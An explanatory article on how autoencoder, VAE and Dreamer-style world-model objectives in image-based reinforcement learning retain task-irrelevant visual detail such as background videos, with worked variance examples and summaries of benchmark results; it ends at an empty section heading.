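# Reconstruction-based representation learning and visual nuisance factors in reinforcement learning

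## What are autoencoders, VAEs and nuisance factors?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that works from camera images receives thousands of numbers per image, few of which matter for choosing its next action. Engineers therefore often train a separate network to compress each image into a short vector, which the agent uses to choose its actions. One long-standing way to train this network is reconstruction, in which a second network rebuilds the image from the vector and training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt image closely matches the original.

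Reconstruction needs no labels or reward, only images, which are easy to collect. But an accurate reconstruction of a room includes its wallpaper, so backgrounds, colours and camera movement can all take up space in the vector, whether or not they are useful to the agent.

### A walker with a film playing behind it

Many experiments on this problem use a family of simulated bodies that Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite*. One is the walker, a flat two-legged figure on a floor. A film could be playing on the wall behind it, such as one of a street with cars going past.

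At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the scene. In practice this is usually the last three frames stacked together, because a single frame does not show how fast a leg is swinging. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses 84 × 84 frames, so one stack contains 63,504 numbers. The agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then picks an action. For the walker, an action is six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive its joints. The simulator moves the body and returns a reward between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the walker is doing what the task asks. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of 1,000 steps, so its maximum is 1,000.

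The suite can also skip the camera and give the agent 24 numbers that describe the walker's posture and velocities. Yarats and colleagues ran the same standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) both ways for 1,000 episodes on the walking task, with no film in the background. It reached a return of 974 from the 24 numbers and 33 from pixels. The reward is one number per step, and an agent learning from pixels has to use it to train a visual system as well as a policy. This gap is the reason for giving the visual system something else to learn from.

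### The three objectives

An encoder is a network that maps an image x to a short vector z, called the latent, and a decoder is a network that maps z back to an image. The latent is far too small to store the image pixel by pixel. For example, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) compresses frames of 12,288 numbers into latents of 32 numbers.

The plain autoencoder trains the two networks together to minimise

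‖ decoder(encoder(x)) − x ‖²

averaged over many images. In words: encode the image, decode the result, subtract the original pixel by pixel, square every difference and add them up. Nothing in the sum marks a pixel on the walker's knee as more important than a pixel on a passing car.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, put noise into the latent and a price on using it. Their variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that outputs two numbers for each latent coordinate, a mean μ and a spread σ. The latent is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training maximises

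E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over draws of z. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with fixed spread, this term is the autoencoder's squared error with the sign flipped, up to a scale and a constant. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this particular image, q(z | x), lies from a fixed prior p(z) that is the same for every image. The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, and then the KL term has a simple form, summed over the latent coordinates:

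½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² )

A latent coordinate adds nothing to the KL term if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then it is noise and carries no information about the image. Suppose a coordinate encodes the angle of the walker's hip, with μ = 1 on some image. It adds about 0.8 nats to the KL term at σ = 0.5 (a nat is 1.44 bits), and 2.3 nats if it encodes the angle more precisely, at σ = 0.1. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), therefore interpret the KL term as an upper bound on how much information the latent can transmit about each image.

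The β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed in *β-VAE*, changes one thing. It multiplies the price by a number chosen by hand:

E[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Above 1, each extra nat must improve the reconstruction by a larger amount to be worth encoding. Higgins and colleagues derived the formula by maximizing reconstruction quality while keeping the KL term under a limit, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit. They used β = 5 on images of chairs, 20 on rendered faces and 250 on celebrity photographs, and they stress that the best value depends on the dataset and the network.

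The aim of a higher β was disentanglement. A latent is disentangled when each coordinate follows one factor of the scene and stays roughly constant when the others change, so that shape, size and colour each get their own coordinate. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee that the latent holds the information a task needs, or that it leaves out the rest. A latent with one coordinate for knee angle and another for the brightness of the film is perfectly disentangled, even if the brightness is irrelevant to the task.

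### Task-relevant and nuisance factors

To say precisely what "about the film" means, one can split the state of the simulated world in two. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, do so with a model from earlier theoretical work. The state is a pair (s₁, s₂), and four rules govern it:

- the reward depends only on s₁ and the action a;
- the next s₁ depends only on the current s₁ and the action;
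- the next s₂ depends only on the current s₂;
- the image depends on both.

For the walker, s₁ holds joint positions and velocities, while s₂ holds the background, the body's colour and the camera's viewpoint. Under the first two rules, s₂ is useless for choosing actions. Neither the current reward nor the next s₁ depends on it, so no later reward in the episode does either, and any sequence of actions earns the same return whatever the value of s₂. The factors in s₁ are task-relevant, and those in s₂ are nuisance factors.

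The third rule is stricter than it needs to be. A nuisance factor s₂ can depend on s₁, as long as it doesn't affect s₁ or the reward. The argument of the last paragraph still holds, since it didn't use the third rule. For example, the agent controls how far the walker travels along the floor, and this distance can shift the floor pattern in the image. But neither the reward nor the body's balance depends on the distance, so the suite leaves it out of the posture and velocities supplied as the walker's state. Distance travelled is therefore a nuisance factor that the agent controls, which matters for methods that look for whatever the agent's actions change.

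A latent is *sufficient* if it holds everything the task needs, so that the best policy acting on the latent gets as much reward as the best policy acting on s₁. It is *minimal* if it holds nothing more. Two images of the same stride in front of different films would then give exactly the same latent. A perfect copy of the image is sufficient but far from minimal. A latent with joint angles but no velocities is compact but not sufficient, because a leg swinging forwards and a leg swinging back need different torques.

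Sufficiency also depends on what the latent is used for. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, distinguishes sufficiency for prediction from sufficiency for control and argues that the first does not imply the second. A latent can support good forecasts of future images and still lose a distinction that affects the reward. A latent that works well for control may also lack the detail needed for a photorealistic image.

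All of these definitions refer to a reward, so the reward determines which factors belong to s₁ and which to s₂. The suite sets three tasks for the walker (stand, walk and run), with the same body but different rewards. None of these rewards depends on distance travelled. If a fourth task, "stop at the marker", were added, distance would become task-relevant even though the images would look the same. If the walker were rewarded for moving only while the traffic light in the film is green, part of the film would also move into s₁. A procedure that sees only the images therefore cannot reliably sort the two kinds of factor, because the same images are compatible with either sorting. It also needs some further signal, or an assumption about which factors tend to matter that happens to be right.

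### Training the encoder first, or together with the policy

There are two main ways to use a reconstruction objective. The first is to collect images, train the encoder and decoder on them, freeze the encoder, and then train a policy on the latents. This is stable, and the same encoder can serve several tasks. But the reward never influences the encoder, so if the latents leave out information the task needs, policy training cannot recover it.

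In the second scheme, the encoder learns from both the reconstruction error and the reinforcement learning objective, so errors in predicting reward can also affect what the latent keeps. This joint training is harder to get working. Yarats and colleagues tested a range of schemes between the two. They first pretrained a β-VAE, then alternated between updating it and updating the policy, with no shared gradients. The agent did better the more often they updated the β-VAE, but it never matched an agent given the true state. When they let the policy's gradients into the β-VAE's encoder, training became unstable and the results got worse. They attributed this to noise in the β-VAE's latent and shifting gradients from the policy, and joint training worked after they changed both.

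### The Distracting Control Suite

The original suite is poorly suited to studying nuisance factors because it has hardly any. The camera, lighting and background stay constant, so almost every change in the image reflects a change in the body. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds colour, camera and background distractors to six of the original tasks without changing the physics. The colour and camera changes scale with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1, and the background distraction scales with the number of videos used.

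| Distractor | What changes | What greater difficulty means |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Footage from a public video dataset (DAVIS 2017) replaces the sky behind the scene | More videos to draw from, up to 60 |
| Colour | The colour of every body in the scene shifts, separately in red, green and blue | Larger and faster shifts |
| Camera | The camera's position, distance and roll | A wider range of poses and faster movement; at the maximum, from half to two and a half times the original distance |

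Each distractor has a static form, which changes only between episodes, and a dynamic form, which changes smoothly from frame to frame. The dynamic background plays a video forwards and then backwards, so there are no cuts.

The three factors are quite different problems for an encoder. The film appears beside the walker, so an encoder could in principle discard it by ignoring that part of the frame. Colour is on the walker itself, so the encoder can't remove it that way. A moving camera changes where every limb appears, so the encoder has to estimate the viewpoint to correct for it, then leave the viewpoint out of the latent.

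Ortiz and colleagues later built a fixed dataset of recorded episodes with the same kinds of distractor, using synthetic clips of falling objects as backgrounds. It stores the true state with each image, so researchers can check both what information a latent keeps and how well the agent performs.

### How reconstruction entered reinforcement learning

In *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, Lange and Riedmiller (2010) trained deep autoencoders on synthesised and real images and learned policies on the resulting features, with no hand-built image processing. Their method recomputed the features of all stored experience after each autoencoder update, which made it hard to scale.

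Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, applied the idea to a real PR2 robot. Their encoder could output only positions in the image, which pushed it towards tracking objects. It still used some features to encode changes in lighting and camera exposure, because this improved reconstruction. The team therefore pruned features that were not consistently present in images of the goal. On a task of pushing a Lego block, the robot then finished an average of 0.9 cm from the target, compared with 4.6 cm for a controller without vision. With the same autoencoder and no pruning, the controller became unstable and did not train. A more conventional autoencoder reconstructed the images more accurately and also gave an unstable controller, but it differed in too many ways to attribute the instability to nuisance detail.

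Ha and Schmidhuber made the approach famous. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving in a car-racing game, trained a VAE on the frames, and trained a second network to predict the next latent. Only the controller, which had 867 parameters, had access to the reward. It scored 906 on average, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber reported that the VAE failed to reproduce tiles on the road, which the car earned its reward for visiting, whereas their VAE for a second game, based on Doom, faithfully reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls. They suggested that training the VAE together with a model that predicts reward might direct it to the parts that matter but make the encoder less reusable for new tasks. The later Dreamer agents, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them, merged the visual and predictive parts into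 one jointly trained model. They also learned to predict reward but still reconstructed the image.

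## Why does minimising pixel error keep nuisance detail?

Many different images can share one latent z, and the decoder has to output a single picture for all of them. Under squared error the best choice is their average. Write m for that average and c for any picture the decoder might output instead. Over the images that share z,

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

because deviations from an average sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. The first term on the right does not depend on the decoder, and the second is zero when c = m. Suppose the latent records the walker's posture but not whether a car is passing in the film. The best decoder then draws the correct posture in front of a ghostly car, as opaque at each spot as cars are frequent there.

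With the decoder at its best, the loss is the variance of the image that remains once z is known, averaged over latents. The law of total variance relates this to the variance of the whole dataset:

Var(x) = Var( m(z) ) + E[ Var( x | z ) ]

Each variance is a sum over pixels. The left side is a property of the images, so training cannot change it, and the last term is the loss. An encoder that minimises the loss therefore maximises the middle term, the variance that the latent explains. Every unit of explained variance counts the same, whichever object it comes from, and the reward does not appear in the loss. The same holds for a VAE with a fixed-variance Gaussian decoder, whose KL term adds a penalty per nat that doesn't depend on reward either.

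### A linear autoencoder keeps the directions of largest variance

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, we can work out exactly what information is kept. Each latent unit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the output is a weighted sum of k fixed patterns, where k is the number of units. We assume the average image has been subtracted, which keeps the algebra short. A direction in image space is a pattern of pixels that change together. The first principal component is the direction along which the data have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. We write their variances as λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, where d is the number of pixels.

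Now let a linear autoencoder keep any k-dimensional set of directions. The variance it explains is

w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_dλ_d

where wᵢ is the share of the i-th principal component that lies inside the chosen set. Each share is between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to k. The sum is largest when the k biggest variances get a share of 1 and the rest get 0. The best linear autoencoder therefore keeps the first k principal components, and its loss is the sum of the variances it discards, λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d.

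A linear autoencoder need not give each principal component its own unit. Plaut (2018) points out in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that the trained weights span the same subspace as the leading components but are not the components themselves. If two units together encode a background and a target, each may hold a mixture of both.

Camera motion fits the same pattern. In *WING*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from first-person video by reconstructing a later frame from an earlier one plus a short latent that describes the change. They prove that, in the linear case, the latent keeps the directions along which the change varies most. Some camera motion therefore survives whenever it contributes to the variance along any of those directions. This is hard to avoid because turning the head shifts the whole image, while a hand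 closing on a cup changes a small patch.

The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that the change is uncorrelated with the current frame. This can't be exactly true of footage whose overall statistics stay constant, because a pixel that is unusually bright now will on average get darker. The conclusion still holds without this assumption. The latent then keeps the highest-variance directions of whatever can't be predicted linearly from the current frame. Liu and colleagues note that their result concerns what the reconstruction retains, and doesn't prove that the camera's pose can be recovered from the latent.

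### A small target on a flickering background

In a simple example, a grey image has 64 × 64 pixels (4,096 in total). The background covers 4,000 pixels, which all share one brightness that varies between images with variance 0.01. Another 16 pixels form a target that is either on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, independently of the background. The remaining 80 pixels never change.

The background pixels all vary together, so they form a single direction with variance 4,000 × 0.01 = 40. Each target pixel has variance 0.25, so the target is a second direction with variance 16 × 0.25 = 4. The total variance is 44.

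Suppose the agent has two buttons and earns 1 for pressing the one that matches the target's state, so the reward depends only on the target.

| What the latent holds | Loss | Share of variance explained | Best possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 0% | 50% |
| Background only | 4 | 91% | 50% |
| Target only | 40 | 9% | 100% |
| Both | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A linear autoencoder with one latent unit encodes the background, because the latent that would solve the task has ten times the reconstruction loss. Its reconstructions look nearly perfect except that the target is always half lit, so an agent using this latent does no better than chance.

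The target's variance per pixel is 25 times the background's, but the background contributes more variance in total because it has 250 times as many pixels. For the two to contribute equally, the target would have to cover 160 pixels, a patch of nearly 13 × 13, or the background's standard deviation would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.03. Background flicker of a few per cent of the brightness range is therefore enough to exceed the variance from a target that switches fully on and off.

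With a second unit, the autoencoder keeps both factors and the loss falls to zero. The latent is now sufficient but not minimal, and more training won't make it minimal because dropping the background would raise the loss from 0 to 40.

### Too narrow and too wide

Losing small task-relevant objects and keeping nuisance detail are separate failures, and fixing one makes the other worse. A narrow latent drops the small objects, and no policy trained on a frozen latent can recover them. A wide latent keeps them along with the nuisance detail, so the policy must learn from reward alone which coordinates, or mixtures of coordinates, to ignore. Narrowing the latent to remove the nuisance removes the target first. In the example, no linear autoencoder of any width keeps the target and drops the background.

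Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, produced both situations in a simulation where they knew the true signal. The signal is four hidden numbers that oscillate smoothly, and the distractor is four more that evolve independently of them. A fixed linear map mixes all eight into 20 observed numbers, and a single setting controls the distractor's strength. The team trained encoders with four latent units, then fitted a linear probe to measure how well the signal could be recovered from the latent.

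As the distractor grew, the VAE's score fell to around zero. Even an untrained random projection of the 20 numbers did better, because it keeps a little of everything in its input, whereas the VAE had learned to encode the distractor. The signal was in principal components 1 to 4 when the distractor was weak and in components 5 to 8 when it was strong. Components 5 to 8 recovered the signal better than JEPA, which has no decoder and trains an encoder to predict its own latent for the next time step.

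The signal was therefore still available to any autoencoder with eight units, but the reconstruction loss did not identify which four to use. Potapov and colleagues added a trainable gate that passes on the four coordinates that are easiest to predict one step ahead. The resulting autoencoder matched or beat JEPA, except for some trouble when there was no distractor. They conclude that the failure came from width and selection, not from reconstruction itself. However, the system is linear, and they had to specify how many coordinates the gate should pass. The selection rule also works only where the signal is more predictable than the distractor.

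The evidence from real image-based agents is looser. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments, the VAE trained on Doom kept the irrelevant wall bricks, while the one trained on a car-racing game lost the road tiles, which mattered to the task. The conference version of their work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), attributes both failures to unsupervised training, which uses no information about the task and so has no way to select the details that will matter.

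The Doom VAE also lost relevant detail, often getting the number of monsters wrong, even though the monsters throw the fireballs that the player has to dodge. The agent still survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 that count as solving the task, and the racing agent also solved its game. A driver probably needs the outline of the road more than the individual tiles, and the outline covers many pixels.

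Ha and Schmidhuber made these remarks in passing, based on how the reconstructed images looked. They did not measure how much variance the bricks or the tiles accounted for, and their two VAEs had latent vectors of different sizes (64 units for Doom, 32 for racing), so the remarks are consistent with the variance account but are not a test of it.

*Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) observes that, for wider latents, reconstruction gives Dreamer a rich training signal when there are few distractions, but pushes the encoder to retain everything in the image, relevant or not, when there are many.

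*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) isolates the effect without images by appending 16 to 256 dimensions of Gaussian noise to the state vectors of simulated robots. The noise does not change the best achievable return. As the number of noise dimensions grew, agents that learned their representation by predicting observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted latents.

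### Why anyone would want to keep everything

There is a good argument for reconstruction when the task is unknown. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, call features generic if a decision-maker who sees only the features does nearly as well on every possible task as one who sees the raw data. They prove that such features exist if and only if some encoder and decoder can rebuild the data with a low probability of error. For any task with losses of at most 1, using the features instead of the data raises the expected loss by at most the probability of a wrong reconstruction.

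A single encoder for all future tasks must therefore keep details such as the wallpaper, because the reward in one of those tasks might depend on them. A detail is a nuisance only relative to a particular reward, and this theorem covers all rewards.

However, the guarantee concerns the probability of getting the data wrong, while autoencoders minimise squared error, and the two can differ greatly. In the 64 × 64 example, the one-unit latent explains 91% of the variance, but any decoder fails to rebuild the exact image from it at least half the time because it has to guess the target's state. For a small target, the guarantee therefore requires a nearly exact reconstruction, not just a low pixel loss.

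### What nonlinear networks change

The argument about average images does not depend on linearity. A deep autoencoder with a squared-error loss also maximises explained pixel variance and has no reward term, though "k units" means something different.

A nonlinear decoder can recover several factors from one number. Suppose the single latent in the example is z = b + 10t, where b is the background's deviation from its average brightness and t is 1 when the target is on and 0 when it is off. Since b rarely goes beyond ±0.3, z is almost always near 0 when the target is off and near 10 when it is on. The decoder can recover t from the cluster that z falls in, then subtract 10t to get b, so one unit is enough to bring the loss close to zero. The rule that one unit must lose the target therefore applies to linear autoencoders, not to autoencoders in general.

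The amount of information the latent can carry limits a nonlinear autoencoder, whether the cap comes from noise in the latent, as in a VAE, or from rounding. Suppose the latent can carry one bit and the background brightness is Gaussian. Using the bit to record the target perfectly would cut the loss by 4. Using it to record whether the background is brighter or darker than average would cut the loss by about 25, although this describes the background only crudely. A second bit, used to distinguish four levels of brightness, would cut the loss by about 10 more. The target gets a bit only when there is a third, because using that one to distinguish eight levels of brightness would cut the loss by just 3.3 more. In a VAE, the KL term sets this kind of limit, and a larger β tightens it.

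Nonlinear networks can also find structure that principal components miss. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) uses data with two hidden directions. The first has extra variance. The second has no more variance than any other direction, but a point's position along it depends on its position along the first in a way that linear correlation does not detect. For example, the second position might tend to be high whenever the first is far from zero, whether positive or negative. A linear autoencoder finds only the first direction, but an autoencoder with a single nonlinear unit can find both, given a suitable activation function.

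This result is encouraging but gives limited help with nuisance factors. The network recovers the second direction because it depends statistically on a high-variance one, and reward plays no part. In the worked example the target is independent of the background, so the network could not recover it this way. The nonlinear autoencoder also had the higher reconstruction error of the two models on held-out data, because no rank-one linear reconstruction can have lower error than the principal component. Choosing between the models by reconstruction error would therefore have selected the one that missed the hidden structure.

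In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) filtered photographs from TinyImagenet, an object-recognition dataset, before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy when they kept only the top principal directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the bottom directions, which explain 20%. (The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The part of the image that matters most for reconstruction was less useful for recognising objects.

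They then tracked several autoencoder architectures during training and found that all of them learned the highest-variance directions first and the useful ones far later. According to their theory, a flexible nonlinear encoder behaves as the linear analysis predicts at the start of training, whatever the decoder. With a linear decoder, it does so throughout training. Variance in natural images falls off very quickly from one direction to the next, so the low-variance directions take exponentially longer to learn. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using a narrow latent.

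Backgrounds worsened the mismatch between the directions useful for reconstruction and those useful for classification. On datasets of objects without backgrounds, the two sets of directions largely coincided, even when the latent was a fifth the size of the input. On TinyImagenet, the overlap grew only in proportion to the latent's size and was complete only when the latent was as large as the image. This agrees with results on the plain control suite, where the body causes nearly all the variation in the image and reconstruction captures it reasonably well.

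In their last experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class set of photographs. The two in each pair were identical except that one also received a classification signal. Both had the same reconstruction error, but accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Given enough capacity, an autoencoder can therefore learn useful features with almost no increase in pixel error. But minimising pixel error does almost nothing to encourage those features, so training needs another signal to produce them.

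All of this concerns object recognition. A control task may depend on large, high-variance features such as the position of a robot's arm, and then the mismatch would be smaller.

### When reconstruction is the better choice

An alternative is to drop the decoder and compare latents instead of pixels. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives when this works better than reconstruction, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly.

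Their data have k important directions, which are free of noise, and some number of irrelevant ones, which contain only Gaussian noise. The encoder is linear with k outputs, just enough to represent the important directions. Training randomly alters, or augments, each sample. A reconstruction model encodes the altered sample and is trained to rebuild the original. A joint-embedding model encodes two altered copies and is trained to make their latents agree, under a constraint that keeps the latents from collapsing to a constant. The augmentation combines some general noise with an imitation of the irrelevant noise scaled by α, which they call the alignment between the augmentation and the nuisance. A model succeeds if, with unlimited data, it learns the same encoder it would have learned from clean data.

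Both methods turn out to rank directions by a score and keep the top k. If the data have variance v along a direction, and the augmentation adds variance a there, the scores are

reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

joint embedding: v / (v + a)

The first is an amount of variance, in pixel units, and the second is the fraction of the variation that survives the augmentation. This is the only difference between the methods in this setting, and it explains the following result.

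Take the simplest case. Every important direction has variance s, every irrelevant one has variance g, and the general noise affects only the important directions, with variance t. To rank the important directions first, each method needs

reconstruction: α² > g(s + t)/s² − 1

joint embedding: α² > t/s

Only the first condition depends on g, the size of the nuisance. The condition for reconstruction is stricter exactly when g > s, that is, when the nuisance varies more than the signal.

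Figures like those in the 64 × 64 example illustrate this. In each row, the variance of the general noise is a quarter of the signal's.

| Case | Signal s | Nuisance g | Noise t | Reconstruction needs | Joint embedding needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak nuisance | 40 | 4 | 10 | no alignment | α above 0.5 |
| Strong nuisance | 4 | 40 | 1 | α above 3.4 | α above 0.5 |

In the strong case, a reconstruction model drops the background only if the augmentation makes it vary with 3.4 times its natural spread. Van Assel and colleagues also prove a comparison between reconstruction and joint embedding for unequal variances. Reconstruction places the weaker requirement on augmentation if every irrelevant direction falls below a threshold set by the important directions, and joint embedding does if every irrelevant direction lies above it. Their corollary does not cover the cases in between.

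Joint embedding still needs help to discard a nuisance. At α = 0, in the simple case, the augmentation leaves the background unchanged, so the background gets the maximum score of 1 and takes the place of the target. Whoever designs the augmentation has to know roughly what the nuisance is and imitate it. In this theory, more data cannot substitute for that, but labels can, because a supervised linear model in the same setting learns to ignore the noise at any α, given enough samples.

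Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding equal Gaussian noise to every pixel does not improve a linear autoencoder's features, and the scores explain why. When a is the same in all directions, v² / (v + a) still rises with v, so the ranking does not change. Masking patches of the image can change the ranking, and it helped on datasets where reconstruction and recognition were badly matched. The best patch size varied between datasets, and masking made results worse on some well-matched ones.

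Van Assel and colleagues tested three existing deep-network methods on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, corrupted at increasing severity by pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur. They trained a linear probe on each set of features. The masked autoencoder MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average between the mildest and the most severe corruption. DINO and BYOL, two joint-embedding methods, lost 10.5% and 12.4%. With pixelation, MAE fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO from 68.7% to 60.2%.

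The effect goes the way the theory predicts, but the test only loosely matches the theory's assumptions. Pixelation and blur degrade the object itself, whereas the theory assumes noise in directions that contain no signal. A video playing behind a walker fits that assumption better than a blurred photograph does.

The theory also leaves out time, actions and reward. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) analysed linear models of reinforcement learning with distractions. They found that predicting the model's own next latent helps more than reconstruction when the agent is also learning from reward, but that reconstruction can provide more useful features when there is no reward signal.

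## Why do reward and dynamics prediction not filter the nuisance out?

A world model trains on image sequences and the agent's actions and rewards, so it has information that a plain autoencoder lacks. However, the usual training loss does little to make it leave out the film behind the walker, even though the film never affects the reward.

### The loss of a Dreamer-style world model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent. At each time step t, its world model holds a state with two parts. The first, h_t, is a recurrent network's summary of earlier latents and actions, which the model computes before it receives the current image. The second, z_t, is the latent that the encoder samples after receiving the image x_t. The model uses both parts to predict the image, the reward r_t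 and a flag c_t that marks whether the episode continues. Another network, the dynamics predictor, predicts z_t from h_t alone.

Leaving out some refinements, training minimises the sum over time steps of

− ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t) + β · KL( q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) )

The first three terms are the prediction errors for the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The KL term measures how far the encoder's latent is from the dynamics predictor's output. The policy learns from sequences that the model generates using the predicted latents in place of the encoder's, so the predictions have to be accurate.

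DreamerV3 uses the KL term twice. One copy, with weight 1, trains the predictor to match the encoder. The other, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce latents that are easier to predict. Both copies switch off when the KL falls below 1 nat.

### One reward against 12,288 pixel values

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which receives 64 × 64 colour images. Its image loss therefore sums 12,288 errors per step, while its reward loss contains one. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DreamerV2, on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss. Dreamer gives the two losses roughly equal weight by default.

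Suppose the film covers 3,000 of the 4,096 pixels, or 9,000 colour values, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With unit-variance Gaussian predictions, a decoder that outputs the average film frame instead of the actual one adds ½ × 9,000 × 0.01 = 45 nats to the loss at every step. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always predicts ½ adds at most 0.125 nats. Reconstructing the film exactly therefore lowers the loss at least 360 times as much as predicting the reward exactly.

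Raising the weight on the reward loss can help. Ma and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three Meta-world tasks, and the agents learned much faster with the larger ones. To find out why, they trained DreamerV2 on a fixed set of recordings of a robot pulling a lever. At weight 1, the model had learned that the lever moves whenever the arm does, so it predicted success and reward even on attempts where the lever stayed put. At weight 100, it predicted these cases correctly. Their method, HarmonyDream, sets the weights automatically by dividing each loss by a learned estimate of its size. It helped little on the plain control suite.

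Giving reward prediction more weight doesn't always enable the agent to learn when a video plays in the background. In *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021) put natural videos behind six control-suite tasks and raised Dreamer's reward weight to 100 or 1,000, depending on the task, but Dreamer still made no meaningful progress on any of them. Ma and colleagues report gains on tasks with natural backgrounds, but they used a later version of Dreamer and adaptive weights, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

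The reward term falls when the state gains information about the reward, but at any weight, it doesn't rise when the state also contains the film. A larger weight can protect task-relevant factors when the model is short of capacity, but the model can still use the remaining capacity for the film. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang et al., 2021) trained Dreamer on the cheetah running task with world models of half, normal and double size. On a plain background, size made little difference. With a video background, all three did much worse, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. These results are consistent with the model spending most of its capacity on the film.

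Dynamics prediction doesn't penalize an encoder for keeping irrelevant information either. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that an encoder that preserves the agent's entire history also meets the requirement to predict rewards and future latents. Any pressure to discard the film has to come from a limit on how much the latent can hold.

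### Why the state stores the film

Dreamer's decoder receives only the current state. Behind this is a modelling assumption, which Freed and colleagues spell out: once the state is known, earlier images and actions say nothing more about the current image. In symbols,

p(x_t | s_t, all earlier images and actions) = p(x_t | s_t), where s_t = (h_t, z_t).

The assumption holds if s_t describes the whole simulated world, including the film, but fails if s_t describes only the walker. Two seconds of footage of a car driving across the wall help predict where the car is now, and the walker's posture doesn't contain that information. The assumption can therefore be true only if the state includes the car. Training maximises a bound on the likelihood of the images under this assumption, so it pushes the state to store anything from the past that helps predict pixels.

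The KL term adds to this pressure. If h_t contains nothing about the car, the decoder depends on z_t for the car's position, and the model incurs a KL penalty for that information at every step. This penalty nearly disappears if h_t contains the car's position and speed, because the dynamics predictor can then predict most of z_t.

Freed and colleagues drop the assumption and let the current image depend directly on past ones. The objective they derive from this has no pixel reconstruction.

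### A fixed prior and a learned prediction

The KL term of a VAE penalizes every nat of information the encoder keeps about the image, because the prior is fixed. The KL term of a world model has a similar form, but it compares the encoder's output with a prediction made from the past, so it penalizes only what the prediction missed.

For one Gaussian latent coordinate, when the encoder and the predictor have the same spread σ, the KL is

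(μ_encoder − μ_predicted)² / 2σ²

Suppose a latent coordinate tracks a cloud drifting across the film, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 on the current frame. Its KL against a standard Gaussian is 2.3 nats on every frame with these values. The KL is only 0.5 nats against a prediction of 0.9 with the same spread, and zero against a perfect prediction. A world model that predicts the cloud well can therefore track it precisely for a whole episode with almost no KL penalty. In DreamerV3, the KL has no effect below 1 nat, so small errors in predicting the cloud add no penalty either.

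A VAE's KL term limits all the information the latent carries about the image, whereas a world model's KL term, averaged over the data, limits only the information the latent adds to what h_t already supplies. The world model's term therefore penalises unpredictable information, but unpredictability is a poor guide to relevance. A goal that appears in a new place at the start of each episode is unpredictable and matters a great deal, while the drifting cloud is predictable and irrelevant.

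Researchers have nevertheless used the KL penalty to control visual detail. According to the DreamerV3 paper (Hafner et al.), earlier world models needed a strong penalty in complex 3D scenes, which contain details unnecessary for control, and a weak one in games with static backgrounds, where a single pixel can matter. DreamerV3's small KL weight and 1-nat floor let one setting work for both kinds of scene, but the penalty still does not distinguish details the task requires from those it doesn't.

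### Films in order and films shuffled

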